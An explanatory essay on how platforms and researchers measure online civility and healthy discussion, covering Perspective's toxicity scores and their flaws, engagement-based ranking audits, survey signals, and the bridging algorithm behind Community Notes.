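Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave the discussion. The instructions to the people who labelled the training data joined these two conditions with "or", so meeting either was enough. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 30 are rude, 20 are likely to drive people away and 10 are both. Only 10 are toxic under the definition, but 40 are toxic under the labelling rule. The angry post about the closed street could count as toxic under that rule because it contains the word "coward", even if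 every councillor stayed to answer it.

The definition also assumes that toxic comments drive people away, but some evidence suggests the opposite. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of adverts they saw. They also cite a study which found that hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and another which found that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to have larger and deeper reply trees.

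These studies are consistent with toxicity driving some people away. A reader can leave a toxic thread and keep scrolling, and a thread can keep growing because three people are still fighting after thirty have left. The same comment may well repel one reader and hold another, and a single score for the text can't capture both reactions. This matters for Twitter's old scheme, which measured receptivity with a model of whether people would leave.

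### Scores without context

Perspective scores a piece of text without knowing who wrote it, who it is aimed at or what came before it. "You coward" gets the same score whether a friend is teasing someone who won't watch a horror film or a stranger is threatening a councillor. Studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that the tool labels counterspeech, in which people answer hateful messages, as hateful. It also tends to flag slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, and it misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It could easily miss the polite reply about people born abroad in the previous section. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation didn't mention, so abuse later in a long post would not affect the score.

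Jigsaw's toxicity scores are hard to interpret because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic, a much larger share than on a normal forum. Suppose toxic comments are four times as likely as harmless ones to score around 0.8. In the balanced dataset, four in five comments with that score are toxic. If only one comment in 100 on a forum is toxic, the odds are 4 to 99, so about 4% of comments with that score are toxic. The score also doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it.

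Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer have to choose a cutoff. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test for language models, uses 0.5, and other researchers have used 0.7. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used 0.82 for Detoxify, an open-source alternative trained on Jigsaw's data, after checking posts by hand. It counted 0.8% of American legislators' tweets as uncivil. A lower cutoff would have given a higher percentage for the same tweets.

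### Are members of Congress getting ruder?

The *Los Angeles Times* article *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (2022) reported that incivility in tweets by members of Congress rose by 23% between 2009 and 2019. The figure came from toxicity scores for 1.3 million tweets, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise the researchers who calculated it for treating toxicity as incivility without discussing the difference. Other researchers have treated toxicity as incivility more openly. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* argues that it is reasonable to assume a toxicity classifier can recognise incivility, since the definition of toxicity mentions rudeness. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) gives both words the same definition, taken from Perspective.

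Gervais, Dye and Chin tested the assumption in 2025 by comparing Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with the judgements of human coders. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best result at any cutoff was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines two quantities:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all the tweets that coders called uncivil

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

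Suppose the coders find 100 uncivil tweets in a sample of 1,000, and the tool flags 200 tweets, 50 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.25 (three in four of its flags are wrong), and its recall is 0.5 (it misses half of the uncivil tweets). Its F1 is 0.33, which is still better than the 0.18 it would get by flagging all 1,000.

Despite this poor result, the 23% rise could be real. If the tool makes the same kinds of mistakes every year, the trend could be right even though many individual scores are wrong. But averaging didn't correct Perspective's errors in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021). People who judged a month of three American news programmes saw significant differences in civility between them, but Perspective couldn't reliably tell the programmes apart. Its scores were mostly noise for material that people judged civil or borderline. Politicians'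 tweets differ from television news, but they presumably include plenty of borderline material too.

A study with a different instrument would be better evidence of a rise. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to score politicians' tweets from 0 to 3 against written instructions. A tweet that criticises a party or policy without insults or contempt scores 0. The score must not depend on whether the claim is true or whether the model agrees with it, and the model is not given the politician's party or country. The study's conclusion agrees with the earlier finding, which makes a real rise more likely, although a language model has its own biases. Critics can at least read and dispute the instructions, and the paper gives the exact version of the model.

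### The same text, scored again

Perspective also had trouble with the simplest test of reliability, rescoring old text. RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Testers give a language model the opening and score the text it adds. RealToxicityPrompts had used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale.

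Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same sentences in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way. According to the paper's table, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49%. The number of sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000. Jigsaw had retrained the model without announcing every update, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain changes this large.

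It makes sense to retrain a toxicity model because people invent new slurs and coded phrases, and the newer scores may well have been better. The damage came from mixing old and new scores. HELM, a public comparison of language models run by researchers at Stanford, kept each model's original toxicity score as it added later models. When HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On the main toxicity measure, 13 scores changed and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

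Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The comparison published with UDDIA, a method from late 2022, reused older scores for rival methods. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods, UDDIA's main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA compared less favorably with its rivals than before.

### Dialect, identity and language

Researchers at Jigsaw discovered early on that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that it flags African-American English too often, as some academic classifiers do, and that it misses hatred aimed at marginalised groups. The score lacks discriminant validity because it partly measures dialect and the mention of an identity.

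Scores also vary by language. One study that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and its English equivalent 0.97. Another found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Outsiders can measure these gaps but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or how they worked. The over-flagging of a dialect could come from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw, and each would need a different remedy.

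### When the same tool filters and grades

These errors became harder to detect as developers used Perspective at several stages of building language models. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove text from training data. Researchers have trained other classifiers on its scores, then judged those classifiers by how well they matched Perspective. Developers have also used it to evaluate finished models, including the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned in its PALMS project.

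Suppose a developer runs a toxicity filter on 10,000 harmless comments, 1,000 of them in a dialect. The filter wrongly removes 30% of the dialect comments and 3% of the others, leaving 700 and 8,730. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 7.4%, and a model trained on the remaining comments will probably handle the dialect less well and use it less. If the developer then grades the model with the same filter, this loss can look like an improvement, because the filter tends to give the dialect high toxicity scores. The developer would need a different measure, or people who speak the dialect, to discover the mistake.

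Similarly, the more closely a classifier trained on Perspective's labels reproduces Perspective's errors, the better it scores on a test that Perspective labelled. Hartmann and colleagues call this amplification, but they concede that they have not measured its size and that their evidence for the loop is mostly qualitative.

### What Perspective did well

Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second, so a researcher with no budget could score millions of comments, which would have been impossible with human coders. In a test on tweets chosen to represent a full day of Twitter, it did very badly at detecting hate speech, but better than the academic models.

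Jigsaw was also unusually open for a company. It released training data, published its own findings of bias and ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that the tool was worse than rivals that outsiders can't inspect, since researchers know so much about its failures partly because Jigsaw was open.

Perspective's original task was also easier, because a news site that uses it to find comments worth checking has a moderator who can read each one and overrule the score. A mistaken flag takes the moderator a few seconds to correct, though no one may ever check the comments that the tool misses. The researchers who counted incivility in Congress had no moderator to correct the labels on 1.3 million tweets. Much of the criticism is about this change of use, and Jigsaw shares the responsibility because it encouraged researchers to adopt the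 tool.

### The closure, and ten requirements for a successor

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says its toxicity service will end on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen, and it wants to work on new problems. It won't help users move to a replacement.

After that date nobody will be able to rerun old studies that used Perspective, so Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with the date of each query. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, and they propose ten requirements for any successor.

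| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a permanent label that researchers can cite |
| Validity | State the construct and where it stops applying |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make the score show how far people agree |
| Languages | Test each language separately and publish the results |
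| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, data and labelling rules to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities it affects, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish regular independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service |

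The fourth requirement would change what the score means. If 6 out of 10 people consider the angry post toxic, its score should be around 0.6, so users can see that people disagree about it.

Hartmann and colleagues find no existing classifier that meets both of the first two criteria. Detoxify learns Jigsaw's concept of toxicity from its training data. OpenAI's free moderation service uses the company's own fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, let users supply a written definition, but then whoever writes it decides what counts as toxic.

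Some of the requirements also conflict with each other. A tool that considers the speaker and the target needs more personal data about both, and publishing details of the annotators could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues have not built such a system or estimated its cost. They cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, as a precedent for moving one out of a company's control. Dynabench began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

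### Distance between texts

Some researchers use embeddings instead of labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare the lists, often with cosine similarity, and report the result as a measure of a social concept such as novelty, creativity or bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Proxy Presumption* that this often just renames the distance between embeddings without checking what it measures.

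An embedding mixes the construct with everything else about a text, including its topic, style and length. In an embedding of three numbers, for example, the first might represent a writer's view of the closed street and the other two the writing style.

| Post | View | Style | Similarity to Alice's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: reopen the street, in plain words | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| Bob: keep it closed, in plain words | −1 | 3, 0 | 0.8 |
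| Carol: reopen it, in legal language | 1 | 0, 3 | 0.1 |

If the engineer measured diversity of opinion by distance, Alice and Carol would look far apart although they agree, and Alice and Bob would look close although they disagree. Hada and colleagues also used cosine similarity in their Fragmentation score, but each number in their lists was a count of tweets already sorted by viewpoint, so its meaning was known. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and usually no single one represents a writer's opinion.

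Li and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on text alone can't guarantee that a model separates the construct from everything else. A model that blends the two can account for the text exactly as well as one that keeps them apart. A particular distance between embeddings may still track a particular concept quite well, but researchers need outside evidence that it does.

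One of their proposed remedies is to have a language model rewrite each text without the quality of interest, and subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's:

estimated construct = score(original) − score(neutral version)

For Alice's post, the neutral version would discuss the same street in the same style without taking a side. The subtraction works only if the rewrite removes the opinion and changes nothing else, but a language model may well make the prose blander too. Li and colleagues also want researchers to collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the construct, and to have independent experts judge whether the scores put the texts in a sensible order.

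### Choosing among many measures

Perspective became a standard partly because researchers had few alternatives at that scale. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that AI has created the opposite problem, because a researcher can now easily produce many plausible measures of one concept. Someone studying discourse could write twenty sets of instructions for a language model, get twenty different trends, and publish the most striking one. They compare this to the 1990s, when cheap computing let economists run thousands of versions of a statistical model, and the field had to develop stricter standards for choosing between them.

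They recommend checking AI-generated scores against explicit criteria and, where possible, a random sample that people have labelled. A simple version of the correction is

corrected share = model's share in all posts − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 12% of 100,000 posts as uncivil. In a random sample of 500 of those posts, the model labels 13% and careful readers label 8%. The model is overcounting by about five percentage points, so the corrected figure for all the posts is 7%, subject to sampling error. This correction works even for a badly biased model, because the sample is used to estimate the bias.

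But the correction can't fix a poor definition. If Ana and Ben labelled the 500 posts using the courtesy team's guide, the correction would give a good estimate of how many posts contain rude words, but the platform still wouldn't know how many of its users give each other reasons.

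## Can the target be inferred from what users do and say?

The courtesy team and the reasons team both had to write down what they meant by respect. A platform could try to skip that step and learn what its users want from what they click, answer and watch, and from asking them questions.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement is any action a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement because it keeps people on the platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. A group of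 Twitter users kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Each comparison was with the platform's full ranking formula, which contains many other terms, so predicted engagement may not account for the whole difference.

People can keep using a service without thinking it does them much good. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found that people who had deactivated Facebook for an experiment valued it less afterwards, and suggested that the usual economic measures may overstate its worth to users.

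Single actions are even harder to interpret. The angry post about the closed street might get forty replies, some from people who also can't reach the clinic and others from cyclists who wish they had never seen the post. The term b × P(reply) in the engineer's formula rewards both kinds of reply. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) add that people click on things to find out what they are and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

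Platforms can choose better actions to predict. In 2012 YouTube began maximising watch time as well as clicks, which lowered clicks at first but raised retention (the rate at which users keep coming back) in the long run. People at the workshop generally thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, were the most useful for predicting retention, though an angry reader may also write one.

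Replies look like especially doubtful evidence of what users value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. They then compared the two rankings of values on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their own values moderately well (0.30), but the values the algorithm amplified did not (−0.15). The posts people liked or reposted also matched their values. For replies, the figure was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), although X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

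Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which users reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this directly, and their evidence on replies is thin. They had labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of these, as they do of engagement generally, only about 65 were replies.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

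A user's feed may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people. If the algorithm also picks the angriest posts from those accounts, the user may like those posts best, or the algorithm may be showing them against the user's wishes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Twitter designed to separate these possibilities.

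In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility towards the other side, and reported how it made them feel about each side.

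The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt at political tweets | +0.37 |
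| Readers' view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for anyone who wants to use engagement as a target. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users liked its choices only slightly better than the chronological feed, and when the subject was politics they liked them less. So users probably hadn't deliberately asked for the extra hostility.

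Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' leaning, hostility and emotions, and got broadly the same results. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, which may fade. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters).

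### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then used the survey answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the parties than those in Twitter's feed.

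But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also became less partisan mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and it did no better than Twitter's feed at improving readers' opinions of them. A resident who hates the street closure might be pleased with such a feed, which would remove insults from cyclists but keep insults aimed at them.

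This part of the study was exploratory and used a pool of only twenty tweets. Twitter's algorithm had chosen half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers broke these ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not get more tweets from their own side. However, that rule uses the researchers' idea of a good discussion as well as the users' preferences.

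### Using one clear action to interpret the others

Most users will never answer a survey about most posts. Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to get from behaviour to value without one. They treat value as a latent variable, which is something that nobody observes directly but that affects things people can observe. V is 1 if the user values a post and 0 if not, and the number to maximise is

P(V = 1 | behaviours)

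which is the probability that the user values the post, given everything the user did with it.

To connect V with behaviour they need one action whose meaning is clear, which they call the anchor. Twitter had a "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody clicks it on a post they value. The method also needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user has done with a post, the chance of clicking the button depends on whether the user values the post.
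- Clicking the button doesn't affect the other recorded actions. This is plausible if it is usually the last thing a person does with a post.
- Once a user has clicked the button, the actions that led up to the click, such as opening the post, reveal nothing more about its value.

Suppose users click "See less often" on 10% of the posts they replied to and 2% of the others. They never click it on posts they value, and they click it on 20% of the posts they don't. Every click must then come from an unvalued post, so

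share of posts unvalued = click rate / click rate on unvalued posts

For posts with a reply, this is 10% / 20%, or 50%. For the others, it is 2% / 20%, or 10%. A reply is therefore evidence against value here, so rewarding replies in the feed would be a mistake.

The 20% is the weak point, because the platform can't look up which posts people didn't value. The next table shows what happens if the 20% is wrong.

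| Click rate on unvalued posts | Unvalued, with a reply | Unvalued, no reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% |
| 40% with a reply, 4% without | 25% | 50% |

If the same rate applies to all posts, a reply remains a bad sign, and only the size of the problem changes. (A rate of 5% would make 200% of the replied-to posts unvalued, so at least one assumption would have to be false.) The last row, where the rates differ, is more worrying. People who reply have read the post and know whether they want less of it, while people who scroll past may not bother to click anything. If the rates differ as much as in that row, a reply becomes evidence that the user values the post, even though the click data are the same.

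Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into a real version of this problem. They applied the method to three days of data on the notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to millions of users, such as news that several friends had liked a tweet. They drew a network of which actions depend on which others, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it, for example. In an early version most actions, including watching a video, appeared to be evidence against value. Then they realised that people were more likely to click "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see what it was. Once the network allowed for this, the results changed:

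| Action | Probability of value, early version | Probability of value, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting probability was 0.5, so on Twitter's data a reply was strong evidence of value, the opposite of the invented example. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (0.91), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app (0.64).

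These figures depend on guesses. The researchers assumed that users valued half of all notifications. To estimate how often people open the ones they value, they compared notifications sent at random with those the algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones. They call this a rough estimate to use with care.

They also revised the model because its results looked wrong, and their main evidence for the final version is that its results look right, which is little more than face validity. They suggest other tests, such as checking whether the estimates predict what users say in surveys, but don't report any. Epstein and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt the high estimated value of replies, though it concerns a different part of the service and a later period.

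The anchor also determines what V means. People can click "See less often" on a courteous argument because it comes from a side they oppose, and the model will treat that argument as worthless. Measuring healthy discussion would require an action that reliably shows whether a discussion was healthy, and no ordinary button does that.

### "Bad for the world"

According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", instead of asking about their own wishes. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", which alarmed some employees.

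A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to move those posts down the feed. In the engineer's formula, H would be the negative of the predicted probability of "bad". The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary seen by the reporters called the results good except for this drop in "sessions", which "motivated us to try a different approach".

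The second version demoted more posts but demoted each one less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But the team wrote in its summary that it tried a weaker version because visits had fallen. H came from the survey, but the number of visits limited how large c could be.

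Cunningham and colleagues report former employees' claim that Facebook picked the question "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. They point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. If Facebook did this, the agreement between users' answers and its misinformation measures is poor evidence that either is valid, because the company would have dropped a question whose answers didn't correlate with those measures.

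### What platforms have learned from other signals

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts in this way, with a model that predicts how everyone else would answer. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute finds the practice "far from pervasive". The workshop probably attracted the platforms most interested in the subject.

The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers. Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy varied with the kind of content, such as cats or politics. Weak predictions can still help when a platform applies them to millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content,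 and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Participants found that asking respondents whether a post makes them angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. They also had trouble getting respondents to answer below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

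Platforms also score the quality of posts directly, using paid raters or classifiers, but short tests of the effects can mislead them. Facebook kept one group of users on a feed with fewer quality terms, such as its penalty for clickbait. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks but recovered by three months. A platform usually tests a new feature for a week or two, which is long enough to see the loss but not the recovery. Facebook's first "bad for the world" model might have looked better after a year, although the lost visits might have been permanent.

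Buttons that let users control their feeds have the opposite problem to surveys, because users decide when to use them. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any of these controls other than following accounts. Some users do so tactically, for instance by reporting opponents' posts to make them less visible to others. But the small amount of honest negative feedback is useful. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to help predict what people would dislike. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10% and raised a survey measure of whether posts lead to useful political discussions by 4.3%.

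Cunningham and colleagues conclude that better quality scores and wider use of surveys about individual posts are the most promising next steps. Several platforms told them that at least one of their survey models also correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers know of no clear public evidence for this.

### Can individual judgements add up to a social good?

Suppose 100 residents see the polite reply arguing that people born abroad should have no say in the street. Eighty want more posts like it, ten are indifferent, and ten, all born abroad, don't want more. The post averages +0.7 on Milli and colleagues' scale and ranks near the top. The survey has measured the residents' wishes correctly, but the average gives the objections of the ten people the post would exclude the same weight as any other dislike.

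"Is this good for the world?" is a better question for this purpose, because it prompts people to think about others. The problem remains, though, since the same eighty may believe the post is good for the world. A platform could count approval only when it comes from both sides of a dispute, but it would then no longer simply be adding up what people say. Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should reflect the values of its designers, the average user or each user separately. Surveying users can't settle that, because someone has to decide how to combine their answers.

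Some qualities of a discussion, such as whether people answer each other's claims, also depend on the posts as a whole. If every resident asks for fewer posts from the other side and gets them, nobody's claims get an answer. A resident may sincerely want the town to have a real argument about the street and still say "no" when asked whether they want to see one more post by a cyclist.

Experiments have so far found that changes to platforms have little effect on broad social outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to ranking typically move measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted contact between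 teenagers and strangers but could hardly raise general well-being. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on some users, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

Ranking could still affect public discussion despite these results, because the experiments change only the feeds of scattered individuals. If the engineer gives one resident in a hundred a calmer feed, people who post about the street will go on writing whatever does well in the old feed, which the other ninety-nine still see. She could learn more by changing the feed for everyone in some towns and comparing them with towns that keep the old feed, but she would need a lot of towns.

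## Can agreement between opponents serve as the target?

A platform that can't settle on a definition of healthy discussion could instead use bridging, which rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively, deliberate or cooperate. A platform can't observe trust directly, so Ovadya and Thorburn look for proxies. They consider "diverse approval", or support for a post from people who would normally oppose its author, particularly promising.

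### Why a procedure appeals

Bridging spares the engineer from choosing between the courtesy team and the reasons team, who could argue about respect for years. She asks people on both sides of the street dispute which replies they approve of, and ranks highest the replies that both sides approve of. Elections work similarly, in that voters can choose a government without first agreeing on what good government is. A company that half its users distrust also has a reason not to decide for itself which posts are respectful or true.

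Somebody still has to decide which divide counts, what question people answer and how much approval is enough. The system also needs a record of who disagrees with whom, which it can build from past votes or likes. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that the system should pick up deep political divides and ignore harmless ones, such as between librarians and people who like fishing.

Diverse approval has to come from opposing camps, unlike majority approval, which one large camp can supply by itself. People can give it without changing their minds. A cyclist might approve of a post about a mother's missed clinic appointments and still want the street closed to cars. Seeking diverse approval also differs from filling people's feeds with posts from the other side, which some research suggests can make relations worse.

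YourView, a non-profit Australian website that ran before the 2013 federal election, used an early version of this approach. Each participant had a credibility score, which rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Support from opponents with high scores counted for more, so participants' scores depended on one another, much as Google's PageRank rates a web page by the ratings of the pages that link to it.

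### How Community Notes chooses a note

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, in which X users write short corrections to misleading posts. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on the system's first four years. Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the pilot, Twitter displayed the notes rated most helpful, but contributors tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics. Twitter then switched to a bridging algorithm.

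Nobody tells the algorithm which party a contributor supports. As *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the LessWrong forum, sets out, it starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0, and most cells are empty because most people never see most notes. The algorithm models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

where

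- μ is the overall mean, which captures how generous ratings are in general.
- i(u) is the rater intercept, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- i(n) is the note intercept, or how helpful people find the note once the other terms are accounted for.
- f(u) and f(n) are the rater factor and the note factor. If they have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if they have opposite signs, it goes down.

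The computer adjusts these values to reduce

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + a penalty for large values

Each rater gets only one factor, so the errors shrink most when that factor captures the main division among raters. In American data this tends to be the division between left and right, though the algorithm has no labels for either. The algorithm penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors, so a note gets a high intercept only if it has a lot of support that the division can't explain.

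X then uses the note's intercept to decide whether to display it. The standard cutoff has been 0.40, but a displayed note stays up until its intercept falls below 0.39.

### Two notes and a hundred raters

Suppose someone posts that the clinic on the closed street has shut down. Note A reads, "The clinic is open, and only the motoring lobby would pretend otherwise." Note B reads, "The clinic is open from 8 to 6 on weekdays," and links to the clinic's website.

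Of the 100 raters, 80 support the closure (camp L, factor +1) and 20 oppose it (camp R, factor −1). Everyone in L rates note A helpful and everyone in R rates it not helpful. Note B averages 0.7 in both camps. To keep the sums short, ignore the overall mean, the rater intercepts and the penalty. For note A, the model has to satisfy

i + f = 1 (camp L)

i − f = 0 (camp R)

which gives i = 0.5 and f = 0.5. Note B needs no factor at all, because the camps agree.

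| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in camp L | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average rating in camp R | 0 | 0.7 |
| Plain average of all raters | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Note A has the higher plain average, but note B has the higher intercept. In this example the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, so the camps' sizes don't affect it. If L grew to 8,000 people, note A's plain average would rise to almost 1, but its intercept would stay at 0.5.

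These intercepts are too high to compare with the real cutoff because the example leaves out the overall mean. If the mean were 0.2, the intercepts would be 0.3 and 0.5, and X would display only note B.

### What X has added

The formula is now only part of the procedure. The ranking guide (Community Notes, 2025) describes several copies of the model running side by side. A "Core" model covers places where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and others cover newer regions and particular topics. The Core model fits the ratings twice and, between fits, drops raters with no record of recognising notes that bridge perspectives. A note also faces a higher threshold, or cannot be shown, if a surprising number of people tag it "Incorrect" whose past ratings suggest they wouldn't.

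In March 2025, X specified a minimum wait of 30 minutes for every note, to gather more ratings. If a separate model predicts that a note will soon lose its helpful status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. This keeps notes from appearing and then vanishing, but it also makes them appear later.

Community Notes later announced that AI programs could write notes, though people with different points of view must still rate them as helpful. By its own count, these programs led to 50% more helpful English notes being shown in one week. Community Notes has also tested an alternative scoring model and early previews of notes that people with different perspectives rate well at first. Meta's *Community Notes* similarly publishes a note only if people who disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

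### Good notes, mostly late

Notes seem to reduce the spread of the posts they correct. In the company's own randomised tests, which Mohammadi and colleagues cite, people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or share the post. In another study they review, reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared.

But that study also found that a note took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If reposts follow the audience, a note that halves the remaining reposts reduces the total by only about a tenth. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours, and a study of 2.2 million posts found an average of about 24 hours. In that study, other users had posted debunking replies to 99.3% of misleading posts within two hours. X's built-in wait of up to three hours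 can explain only a small part of the delay.

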